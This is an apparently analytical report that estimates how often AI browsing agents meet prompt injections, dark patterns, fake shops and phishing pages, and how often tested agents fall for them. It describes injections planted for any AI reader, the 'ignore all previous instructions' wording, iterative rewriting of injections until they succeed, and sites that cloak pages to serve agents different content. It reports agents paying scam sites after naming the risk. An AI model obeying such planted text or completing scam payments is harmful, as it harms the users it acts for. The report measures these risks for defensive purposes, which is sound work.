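The figure of eight pages per million with a prompt injection describes the pages in Common Crawl. Estimating an agent's exposure rate from it requires accounting for which sites the agent visits, how many errors the detector made, how many of the counted pages are independent cases, how the agent finds pages, and what content the crawler couldn't see. For explicit prompt injections on public pages, the first three probably change the rate by less than a factor of ten. The content the crawler couldn't see could matter much more. In the best data on what people use agents for, at least 41% of requests took place on sites that public crawls mostly miss.

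### Weighting by visits

A crawl gives every page equal weight. To get a rate per page view, divide the sites into groups and weight each group's prevalence by the share of the agent's page views that go there:

exposure rate = share of page views × prevalence, summed over groups of sites

In Chrome data from Ruth and colleagues, 70% of people's page loads go to the top 10,000 sites and over 95% go to the top million, which leaves less than 5% for all other sites.

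The table below applies the formula to prompt injections. The shares for a person come from the Chrome data, and every other input is an assumption. The prevalence figures follow the pattern Khodayari and colleagues found, lowest on the top 10,000 sites and rising sharply further down the ranking.

| Group of sites | Injections per million pages | Share of crawled pages | Person | Agent for documents and email | Agent that hunts for bargains |
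|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 1 | 10% | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| 10,001 to 1 million | 12 | 40% | 25% | 9% | 60% |
| All others | 6 | 50% | 5% | 1% | 30% |
| **Injections per million page views** | | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 9.1 |

The person meets injections at half the crawl's rate. The agent that works mostly in popular web apps meets them at a quarter of the crawl's rate, and the bargain hunter meets them at slightly above the crawl's rate.

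Page loads are a better basis for these weights than time, because an agent doesn't linger over a video. In the Chrome data, the top 100 sites received just under 40% of page loads on Windows but over 60% of people's time. Most of the newer data measure time. Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Spend Their Time Online*, found that ten platforms took about half of US desktop browsing time, and PPC Land reports that the top 100 sites in that study took close to 70%. Weights based on these figures would make an agent's browsing look more concentrated on top sites than it probably is. Xavier, in *The Web Unpacked*, estimates that the top 116 domains receive about a third of all web traffic, which is closer to the Chrome figure for page loads.

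Popularity also depends on the country. Ruth and colleagues found that more than half of the sites in at least one country's top 1,000 weren't in any other country's top 10,000. A global list could therefore rank shops that an agent in Austria visits often among the obscure sites, and give them the wrong prevalence.

### What people use agents for

Weights based on people's browsing may not suit agents. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied requests to the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. It classified all the requests from a random sample of 100,000 of the agent's users. Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%.

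The requests were concentrated on a few sites. Google Docs and its sister apps accounted for 12% of them, email services 11%, LinkedIn 9%, YouTube 7% and Amazon 3%. The top 16 sites accounted for 64%, counting all email services as one site and all messengers as another. Requests to shop for services, such as a repair or a subscription, were much more spread out, and the top five sites accounted for only 35% of them.

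Few requests involved buying anything. Searching for products was part of 6.4% of requests, but buying goods wasn't among the ten most common tasks, so it was part of at most 3.3%. An agent that only compares products can still recommend a fake shop, but it won't enter a card number there.

These are shares of requests, but the formula uses shares of page views. At 10% of requests, shopping would make up 36% of page views if each shopping request took ten page views and every other request took two. Yang and colleagues also studied early adopters of one product, who may use agents differently from later users.

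*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarizes a report by the security company Human Security that gives a very different mix, with retail, media and travel accounting for more than 95% of AI-driven traffic. But agents were only a tiny percentage of that traffic, which also includes crawlers and price scrapers, so the Comet data are a better guide to what people ask agents to do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) concludes that evidence on which environments agents access is still limited.

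The browsing data do help with the assumption, used in the fake-shop estimate, that between one in 20 and one in ten of people's page views are on shops. According to PPC Land, commerce sites took 8.9% of desktop time in the study by Lazer and colleagues. If page views are split the same way, the 130 fake-shop pages per million page views become about 1,500 per million *shop* page views. An agent with 36% of its page views on shops would then meet about 500 fake-shop pages per million page views overall.

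### Correcting for detector error

Every automatic detector misses some hazards and flags some harmless items. Let p be the true prevalence, a the share of items that the detector flags, t the share of real hazards that it catches, and f the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. The flagged items consist of real hazards and false alarms:

a = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening:

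p = (a − f) ÷ (t − f)

AutoBot, the dark-pattern detector, caught 97% of the deceptive elements on its test sites, and 90% of the elements it flagged really were deceptive. The value of f depends on how many of the test elements were deceptive. Suppose it was 200 out of every 1,000:

1. AutoBot catches 194 of the 200 deceptive elements.
2. These 194 are 90% of everything it flags, so it also flags about 22 harmless elements.
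3. There are 800 harmless elements, so f is 22 ÷ 800, or about 2.7%.

If AutoBot then flagged 5% of the elements on ordinary sites, the true prevalence would be (5% − 2.7%) ÷ (97% − 2.7%), or 2.4%. About half of the flagged elements would be false alarms, even though AutoBot was right nine times out of ten in the test. If it flagged only 2%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, which would mean that AutoBot makes fewer false alarms on ordinary sites than on the test sites and that the test can't be used to correct the count.

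The formula alone doesn't help with a hazard as rare as prompt injection. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages would produce 1.2 million false alarms in a crawl of 1.2 billion pages, where 9,676 pages had a confirmed injection, so fewer than 1% of the flagged pages would be real cases. Subtracting the expected false alarms wouldn't solve this, because if the true value of f were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the count would be off by 12,000 pages. Researchers would have to label around 60 million harmless pages by hand to measure f precisely enough to distinguish eight per million from zero.

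Khodayari and colleagues instead searched for narrow phrases and then checked the matches. The search flagged 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 were false alarms. That makes f about nine per million, over 100 times lower than 0.1%, yet more than half of the flagged pages were harmless. The share was even higher for hosts, since only 285 of the 999 with a match had a confirmed injection. Between the phrase search and the human review, Google had a Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on its page.

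After a careful review, f is close to zero and the formula reduces to p = a ÷ t, but the review doesn't correct for injections the phrase search missed. If the search caught only half of all injections, the true rate is 16 per million. A random sample is a poor way to measure the share it missed, because 100,000 random pages would contain only one or two injections. It would be more practical to search part of the crawl with a different method, confirm the results by hand, and check how many of the confirmed injections the phrase search also found.

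### Allowing for clusters

The 9,676 pages are on only 285 hosts, so they aren't independent cases. A single wording, which tells the AI system to write a story about some topic, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Treating the pages as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 8.2 per million, which is too narrow.

For a rare hazard, the standard error of the page count is roughly:

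√(n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + …)

Here n₁ is the number of affected pages on the first affected host, n₂ the number on the second, and so on. If every host had one affected page, the formula would give the square root of the number of affected pages, the usual result for independent cases. Hosts with many affected pages increase the result quickly because the formula squares their counts.

Khodayari and colleagues don't list the number of pages for each host, but their counts for the most common wordings allow a rough calculation. Five wordings account for about 3,370 pages. Suppose these pages are on six hosts in Common Crawl, with one wording's 1,463 pages split evenly between two of them. Suppose also that the other 6,310 pages are spread evenly over the other 279 hosts. The standard error is then about 1,460 pages, or 15% of the total, and the 95% interval is 5.7 to 10.5 per million. A sample of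 44 independent pages would give the same precision. The true interval is probably wider, because the other hosts are unlikely to have equal numbers of pages.

Someone with the full data could calculate the interval by resampling hosts. A program draws hosts at random from the crawl, with replacement, until it has as many as the crawl contained. It then recalculates the rate, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of those rates is the interval. Resampling individual pages instead would again make the rate look more precise than it is.

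Hosts aren't always independent either. In the combined data from Common Crawl, Censys and Shodan, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely appears on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. One operator or one shared server configuration could well account for nearly all of them. Shops that get their dark patterns from the same outside supplier aren't independent of each other for the same reason.

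Weighting by visits can widen the interval further. If a page on a popular job board contains an injection, and the board gets as many visits as 100 small sites, the estimate depends heavily on whether the crawl included that page.

### How the agent reaches a page

Traffic data reflect how people choose pages, through links, bookmarks and search results, and an agent may choose differently. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing returned an average of 10.3. Of all the domains in the results, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' answers, and the AI engines tended to cite less popular domains.

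In the example with three groups of sites, moving 20 percentage points of the person's page views from the top 10,000 sites to the middle group would raise their rate from 4.0 to 6.2 injections per million. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI engines were no safer than Google and Bing, although they cited fewer sources. Most of the queries came from trending topics, such as entertainment and sports, so the results may not apply to shopping.

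Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, started with 100 websites already known to be malicious and built queries from those sites' addresses and keywords. They found that 47% of the responses from seven AI search engines were risky. That figure measures how often an engine presents a malicious site to someone who is practically searching for it, so it is weak evidence about ordinary searches.

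An agent can also skip search and go to an address that its language model supplies from memory. For Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, in plain questions such as a user might ask. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains:

- 64 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand.
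- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive, so an attacker might be able to take some of them over.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft found that 33 of the 97 distinct domains chatbots gave for login pages (34%) didn't belong to the brand. That doesn't support its conclusion that over a third of people who ask a chatbot for a login page could end up on such a site, because a correct domain counts once even if the models gave it hundreds of times. If Netcraft had asked 1,000 questions and each of the 33 wrong domains had come up once, only 3.3% of the answers would have been wrong. Netcraft also didn't report that any of the 97 domains was a phishing site. It did find one case of phishing elsewhere, when the AI search engine Perplexity gave a fake Wells Fargo page as its top link for logging in to the bank.

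GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and there seems to be no similar test of login addresses on current ones. The nearest evidence is about names of software packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that leading models from that year still invented package names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The best model repeated some of its invented names, producing only 605 different ones across 1,098 mentions. People had already registered some of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

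Models can also repeat malicious addresses that are already in use. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) audited four models and found that all four produced the same 2,029 malicious domains. The audit used prompts designed to elicit such addresses, so it doesn't measure the rate in normal use. But the overlap suggests that switching models would offer limited protection.

The exposure rate for this route is the product of three factors. Suppose an agent uses an address from memory in one task in ten, 3% of those addresses are wrong, and attackers control 1% of the wrong ones. The agent would reach an attacker's page in 30 of every million tasks. At ten pages per task, that is three per million page views, which equals the low end of the earlier phishing range for agents that don't read messages. All three inputs are assumptions, and the last could rise quickly if attackers register the made-up names that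 models produce most often.

Email is probably a more important route, since email services accounted for 11% of requests in the Comet data. The estimate for a general-purpose browser agent should therefore be the higher range, 30 to 60 per million page views, unless its developer blocks links from messages.

### What crawls can't see

The largest gaps in public crawls are logged-in pages and social media. In the Comet data, Google's document apps, email, messengers, LinkedIn, Instagram, X and Facebook together accounted for 41% of requests, so public crawls provide almost no evidence about hazards in a large part of what agents read. Some of this content is fairly safe, such as a document the user wrote. But anyone can send an email, and strangers can comment or send messages on most social networks.

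Crawls also leave a gap at checkout, which even the crawler in *Dark Patterns at Scale* often failed to reach. An agent that buys something also sees the payment page, the offers that follow it, and perhaps a subscription form. Telemetry from real customers could cover these steps, but the telemetry studies of scams recorded only which web addresses people opened.

Cloaking can hide a hazard even on a public page that a crawler visits, because websites can tell automated visitors from people fairly easily. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by people, simple bots and AI agents. It trained four classifiers on features such as mouse movement, typing and timing from two shopping tasks and tested them on a third, repeating this so that each task served as the test. In 600 test visits, the classifiers sometimes confused bots with agents but never confused either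 with people. Only 24 of those visits were by people, so the results are compatible with misclassifying up to about 12% of human visitors.

*A Whole New World* (2025) lists other signs that a visitor is an agent, including traces of the automation software, the identifiers of browser extensions, and forms that fill in instantly. Some developers also publish how to recognize their agents. The security company SPLX showed in controlled tests that a site can use one simple server rule to detect an AI system from the name it sends with each request and give it a different page. These demonstrations show that agent-only pages are possible, but not how many exist.

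If a share c of the pages with a hazard hide it from crawlers but show it to agents, the true exposure rate is the measured rate divided by (1 − c). The true rate would be twice the measured rate if half of these pages hid the hazard, and ten times the measured rate if nine in ten did. To estimate c, researchers could open the same pages at the same time with an ordinary browser, a known crawler and several agents, and compare what each receives. They would need a very large sample for prompt injections, but a smaller one for search ads and fake shops.

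Cloaking can also protect an agent. Scammers who hide from security crawlers may show a harmless page to any visitor that connects from a data center. An agent running on a cloud server could then avoid a scam that would reach an agent running in its user's own browser.

### Exposure rates for each hazard

The table below combines these corrections with the prevalence estimates for the four hazards. For explicit injections, the low end combines the rate for screenshots (0.3 per million) with the page views of an agent that mostly handles documents and email. The high end is the top of the host-based interval for complete code and headers. For instructions that promote a product, the low end comes from explicit injections on web pages and the high end from llms.txt files.

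The fourth column gives each hazard's rate per million page views for a shopping agent, so that the hazards can be compared. It assumes that each task involves ten page views, one purchase from a new shop and one sponsored search result, and that each page has three ads. The rates apply only to hazards that the agent's software passes to the model.

The grades mean the following:

- **Strong:** Researchers counted the hazard in agents' own page views. None of the hazards qualifies.
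- **Fair:** There is at least one large count with checked labels, and most of the uncertainty comes from converting it to an agent's browsing.
- **Weak:** The counts are old, disagree by a factor of ten or more, or cover a different kind of browsing.
- **Very weak:** There is no direct count of the hazard on ordinary web pages.

| Hazard | Exposure rate | Unit | Per million page views | Evidence |
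|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dark pattern in a shop | 11% to 37% | Shops visited | 11,000 to 37,000 | Fair |
| Consent banner that makes refusing harder than accepting | 7% to 30% | Sites visited for the first time | 7,000 to 30,000 | Fair |
| Hidden charge or subscription | 0.1% to 6% | Shops where the agent buys | 100 to 6,000 | Weak |
| Malicious display ad | 0.01% to 1% | Ads shown | 300 to 30,000 | Weak |
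| Abusive search ad | 0.16% to 0.7% | Sponsored results for brand names | 160 to 700 | Weak |
| Fake shop | 0.01% to 0.3% | Page views | 100 to 3,000 | Fair |
| Phishing page, agent doesn't read messages | 3 to 60 per million | Page views | 3 to 60 | Weak |
| Phishing page, agent reads messages | 30 to 60 per million, possibly more | Page views | 30 to 60 or more | Weak |
| Explicit prompt injection on a public page | 0.1 to 10 per million | Page views | 0.1 to 10 | Fair |
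| Instruction to promote a product | 1 to 175 per million | Page views | 1 to 175 | Very weak |
| Injection on social media, or on a page shown only to agents | Unknown | Page views | Unknown | Very weak |

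## How often is an agent misled when it meets a hazard?

In tests from 2026, agents carried out 0.5% to 4% of prompt injections taken mostly from real websites, and made 28% of the payments requested on scam sites. In the two largest tests of dark patterns, agents from 2025 fell for 32% to 79% of them. Testers who kept revising an injection until it worked on a given agent succeeded up to 95% of the time. Crawls count ordinary injections, so the lower injection rates are the ones to combine with the exposure rates above.

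### Dark patterns

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 tasks, each with one dark pattern that a careful visitor could avoid. Of these tasks, 600 used generated websites and 100 used saved copies of real ones. Each agent attempted each task ten times. The agents fell for the pattern in 60% to 79% of attempts on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the real ones. On versions of the generated sites without the dark patterns, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never took the unwanted action. The dark patterns therefore caused nearly all of the failures.

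The generated patterns don't seem unusually hard, since rates on the real sites were only slightly lower. The software could have kept strengthening each pattern after an agent had tried it, but the researchers ran only one round to avoid tailoring the patterns to that agent.

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, measured about half that. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live sites, including Amazon and Booking.com, and wrote 313 tasks that led past them. Five agents fell for 32% to 38% of the patterns they responded to. The type of pattern mattered much more than the choice of agent:

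| Inserted pattern | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 85% to 92% | 82% |
| Preselected option | 63% to 87% | 56% |
| Trick wording | 48% to 66% | 53% |
| Disguised ad | 16% to 55% | 40% |
| Pop-up ad | 0% to 34% | 14% |
| Forced action | 8% to 17% | 8% |
| Wording that shames visitors who decline | 3% to 17% | 15% |
| Fake social proof | 6% to 7% | 9% |
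| Visually favored button | 0% to 5% | 0% |

The patterns in the first two rows work unless the visitor opens a line of fine print or unticks a box, and they are the most likely to cost money. Shops use messages about other customers far more often than these patterns, and the fake ones hardly worked here. By these figures, an agent would ignore many of the dark patterns it meets while shopping, but fall for most of those likely to cost money.

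In DECEPTICON, by contrast, social proof worked on agents far more often, 60% to 94% of the time. Task wording is one likely reason. One DECEPTICON task was to buy "the best Air Fryer", so a message praising one model supplied an answer. Many SusBench tasks named a product or a rule for choosing one, and the fake social proof could promote something unrelated, such as a free trial. If that explains the gap, agents with vague instructions are much easier to mislead.

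Failure rates also depended on how the agent read the page. The two agents that saw only screenshots fell for about a third of the pop-up ads, often because the close button was hard to see. The three that also received a list of page elements fell for at most 7%. But those three clicked 31% to 55% of the disguised ads, compared with 16% for the screenshot agents. In some cases their software had labeled the fake button but left out the word "Advertisement" next to it. The disguised-ad figures are the closest available to the click rates assumed earlier for malicious ads, but they cover only ads that looked like a working part of the page.

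### How people did on the same patterns

In both studies, people fell for about a third of the patterns. In DECEPTICON, 200 participants fell for 31% on the generated sites and 33% on the real ones, and in SusBench, 29 participants fell for 32.5%. But DECEPTICON found agents roughly twice as easy to mislead as people, while SusBench found no detectable difference.

The SusBench participants had a median age of 25, were well educated, and shopped online at least once a week. Other people might be misled more often. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in which dark patterns substantially increased sign-ups for unwanted services and less educated people were more susceptible. They also cite a test in which removing the opt-out button from cookie banners raised consent rates by more than 20 percentage points. An agent that avoids dark patterns only as well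 as the SusBench participants could therefore still do better than some users would on their own.

### Are more capable agents easier to mislead?

Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns often misled agents. Across four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, the share of attempts in which the dark pattern worked rose from 38.5% for the smallest model to 73.7% for the largest. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason for longer raised its rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, though more reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3. In one task, Gemini closed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer and, when it reasoned only a little, dismissed it as marketing. When it reasoned for longer, it later treated the pop-up's message as a hint that the air fryer was worth buying, and bought it.

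Part of this trend arises because an agent that gets stuck can't buy the wrong thing. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of the tasks. In at least 49.8% of its attempts (100% − 38.5% − 11.7%), it neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern. The same calculation gives a minimum of 46% for Gemini with little reasoning and 2% with the most.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four websites and ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, three times on each of 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern. They recorded whether the agent fell for the pattern and whether it finished its task. On average, the agents fell for 41% of the dark patterns. The last column below covers only the runs in which the agent finished its task, and is calculated from the paper's counts.

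| Agent | Fell for the pattern, all runs | Avoided it but failed the task | Fell for it, completed tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 12% | 72% |
| BrowserUse | 69% | 17% | 77% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 38% | 64% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 56% | 31% |
| WebArena | 15% | 67% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 66% | 28% |

Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings of runs in which weak agents failed the task and avoided the pattern. In some, the agent had stalled or given up before reaching the pattern. Those runs aren't evidence about susceptibility, because the agent never met the hazard. Counting only completed tasks shrinks the gap between the most and least susceptible agents from a factor of six to about 3.5, though the weaker agents may have completed mainly the easier tasks.

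All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones show the opposite trend in a different test. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine simulated marketplaces in which each task has exactly one best product. Each marketplace has a neutral version and a manipulative version, which has the same products and true prices but adds eight ways of steering customers, such as sponsored placement and fees that appear late. Models from five families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs on the neutral versions and 17.3% on the manipulative ones.

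In the general retail shop, with steering turned on and the models reasoning only a little, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product. GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%, which rose to 90% when Sol reasoned for longer. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) also found that larger models were more faithful to their users, and noted that this contrasts with DECEPTICON.

Current models can still be misled when the catalog is large. With 2,112 products, Sol with long reasoning bought the best one in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with steering, where it stopped each time on the first of 88 pages of results.

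A neutral version makes it possible to separate steering from ordinary mistakes. If an agent chooses correctly in a share C of neutral runs and a share D of steered runs, steering spoils this share of the purchases it would otherwise get right:

(C − D) ÷ C

Across all nine marketplaces, Sol with little reasoning scored 91.0% without steering and 53.8% with it, so steering turned 41% of its good purchases into bad ones. For the five families together, the figure is 78%. Both figures assume that steering never turns a bad choice into a good one. These failures are mild compared with a hidden subscription, because the agent often bought a product that met the user's requirements but wasn't the best available.

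None of these 2026 tests repeated DECEPTICON's tasks on current models. The 2025 rates are probably too high for the best agents now, but it's hard to say by how much.

### Fake shops and phishing pages

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites as working copies and wrote 377 tasks for them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way. Six current models, most of them small and fast, attempted each task once. An attempt counted as a deception if the agent took the final step, such as paying, even if it also warned the user.

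The deception rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so they didn't avoid scams simply by refusing to buy things.

Agents went ahead in 28% of the cases that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for a login, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. On sites that take payment and don't deliver, which are the closest match to the fake shops in the exposure estimates, the average rate was 31%, and individual models ranged from 16% to 49%. On credential-phishing sites, individual models ranged from 4% to 10%.

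In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner that, according to the site, wouldn't count toward the rent, but paid it anyway. Agents that continued despite a concern they had expressed usually cited the user's request. When asked directly whether each site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams.

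In tests with three of the models, adding one sentence to the request to warn that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points. It also lowered the completion rate on legitimate sites by three points. How easily an agent is deceived therefore depends on its developer's instructions as well as on the model.

The 31% for fake shops could easily be too low. Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, and they had to add one to about half of the sites. Some fake shops on the real web show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive. The figure could also be too high, because larger models might do better and many products ask the user to confirm a purchase.

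Wu and colleagues didn't test people. The browsing records discussed earlier can't fill that gap, because they don't show which visitors intended to buy.

Agents' caution with passwords may not extend to login prompts designed to deceive them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoginTrap* that such prompts obtained private data in 86% of attempts on average.

### Prompt injections from real websites

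Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections they had found would work. They chose 100 with different wordings and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total, and the researchers read every answer. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection |
|---|---|---|
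| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% |

Plain text was the riskiest format. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a passage was hidden, so the injection looks like any other sentence on the page. Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, and the other groups followed 2.4% to 3.4%. The 0.6% for closed models therefore understates the risk for an agent that reads extracted text. Some of the rates for the other formats are low partly because many models produced no usable answer when a page's full code was too long for them.

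The models in these runs only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the runs measure one step of what an agent does. They also weight each wording equally, although a few wordings account for a large share of the affected pages. If the most common wordings work unusually badly or well, the rate per page would differ from the rate per wording.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested full agents in *BrowseSafe++* (2026). Most of their injections came from pages that a deployed browser agent had opened between September 2025 and September 2026. About a sixth of the full collection came from an earlier, artificial benchmark. The researchers left each injection unchanged, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and gave the agent an ordinary task on that page.

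The researchers ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks. If the original injection failed, a program used the agent's behavior to rewrite the injection and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. A run counted as a success only if it achieved the attacker's goal. The last column covers goals that require the agent to change something, such as a file or message, rather than give a different answer.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision, all goals | After revision, goals that change something |
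|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 93% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 94% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95% | 91% |

Results on the original injections (first column) poorly predict results on the revised ones (second column). GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 both resisted over 99% of the original injections, but revised ones worked on Kimi K2 for nearly every task. Sonnet 5 fell for more of the original injections than either, but resisted the revised ones best.

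The rate for original injections also depends on what counts as following one. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had another model judge whether the agent's answer or actions followed the injection at all. By that measure, Sonnet 5 followed at least 20% of the injections, including many it had correctly flagged as attacks when asked. The two tests used different samples, but the tenfold gap between their rates suggests that agents often follow part of an injection without achieving the attacker's goal.

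### Attacks that testers write

Most published prompt injection rates come from attacks that professionals or automated systems write for the test. These rates have fallen quickly. In Anthropic's test of Claude in Chrome, described earlier, the rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. The table adds developers' figures reported by VentureBeat, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

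| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | 0% of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra, Luna) | OpenAI's tests of injections in outside content | 3.8%, 3.3%, 2.9% |
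| Most vulnerable Gemini model | ART benchmark, up to 100 attempts | 75.6% |

The attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. Even the two browser results for Opus 5 differ, at 0% and 3.8%, although the 0% comes from 129 scenarios and is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Newer models seem to have improved further. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for the two models, reports an improvement.

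Allowing 200 attempts instead of one raised the attack success rate on Opus 4.6 from 17.8% to 79%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸), so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. Opening a page with a fixed injection is closer to the one-attempt test, because the injection doesn't change after each failure.

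### Which rate belongs in the calculation?

Testers' attacks are more effective than injections on ordinary websites for several reasons. Testers aim at a particular agent and task, while many real injections are instructions for any AI system that reads the page to produce random numbers or a story. Testers can also learn from failures and keep the versions that work. Finally, nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are direct attempts to override the original task, often with some form of "ignore all previous instructions", a well-known wording that developers can train their models to resist.

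A susceptibility rate must cover the same hazards as the exposure rate it multiplies. The crawl found eight pages per million with an explicit injection. GPT-5.5's susceptibility rate for original injections is 0.49%, which gives 8 × 0.49%, or 0.04 successful injections per million page views. Its rate after revision would give 5.2, 133 times as many, but using that rate would mean assuming that someone had made up to 64 attempts to tailor every prank in the crawl to GPT-5.5.

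The low rate is safe to use only while tailored injections are rare. If a share q of the injections an agent meets are tailored, its average susceptibility is:

(1 − q) × rate for ordinary injections + q × rate for tailored injections

The average doubles for GPT-5.5 when q reaches 0.8%, or about one injection in 130, and for Sonnet 5 when q reaches 7%, or one in 14. Neither the crawls nor the agent tests measure q.

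The problem is smaller for dark patterns and scams. Their designers already want visitors to spend money, and many of their tricks work on agents without changes. The table below gives ranges for these hazards as they exist now.

| Hazard | Susceptibility | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fake social proof | 6% to 94% | 2025 models, depending on the task |
| Hidden charge, subscription or preselected extra | 12% to 92% | Low end from 2026 models on subscription scams, high end from 2025 models on hidden information |
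| Disguised ad (click only) | 16% to 55% | 2025 models, ads inserted into live sites |
| Fake shop, when the task is to buy | 16% to 49% | 2026 models, rebuilt scam sites |
| Phishing page | 4% to 10% | 2026 models, rebuilt scam sites |
| Explicit prompt injection | 0.5% to 4%, or 20% and above if partial compliance counts | Injections mostly from pages that an agent had opened |

Combining the fake-shop rates with the exposure estimates requires two adjustments. The fake-shop rates are per shop, while the exposure rate is per page, and an average encounter covers 2.2 pages. The fake-shop rates also apply only when the user has asked the agent to buy something. Few requests in the Comet data were for purchases, so most visits to a fake shop would probably end without a payment even if the agent trusted the site.

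## What failure rate is acceptable at deployment scale?

If AI agents load a billion pages a day and their operators will tolerate one successful command injection a day, the agents can obey up to 0.85% of the command injections they meet. In the test on injections mostly from real websites, three of the seven agents failed less often than that. Shopping agents are further from a reasonable target. To match the fraud rate of European card payments, an agent might have to pay no more than one in 80 (1.25%) of the fake shops it meets. Agents in tests paid 16% to 49% of them.

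### Dividing the budget by the encounters

A harm budget is the number of harmful outcomes that an operator will allow in a given period. Expected harms equal page views × exposure rate × susceptibility. Setting that equal to the budget and solving for susceptibility gives:

allowed susceptibility = harm budget ÷ (page views × exposure rate)

The part in parentheses is the number of times agents meet the hazard. If they meet it 200 times a day and the budget is two harms a day, they can fall for it 1% of the time. A result above 100% means that agents would stay within the budget even if they fell for the hazard every time.

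An operator can also state the budget as a rate, such as one harm per 10,000 tasks. The allowed susceptibility is then the budgeted rate divided by the exposure rate per task, whatever the volume. If the budget is a fixed number of harms, agents have to become more reliable as traffic grows. A budget of 100 harms a day allows one harm per 10,000 tasks at a million tasks a day, but only one per 100,000 at ten million. A rate makes sense for harms to users, who mostly care about their own risk, but a fixed number makes more sense when the total matters, for example to a bank that has to investigate every case.

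### From page views to tasks

A user is more likely to ask how often a whole task goes wrong. If q is the per-action failure rate and a task takes k page views, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For a long task with k = 50:

| Per-action failure rate | Chance that a 50-page task goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
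| 1 in 100 | 39.5% |

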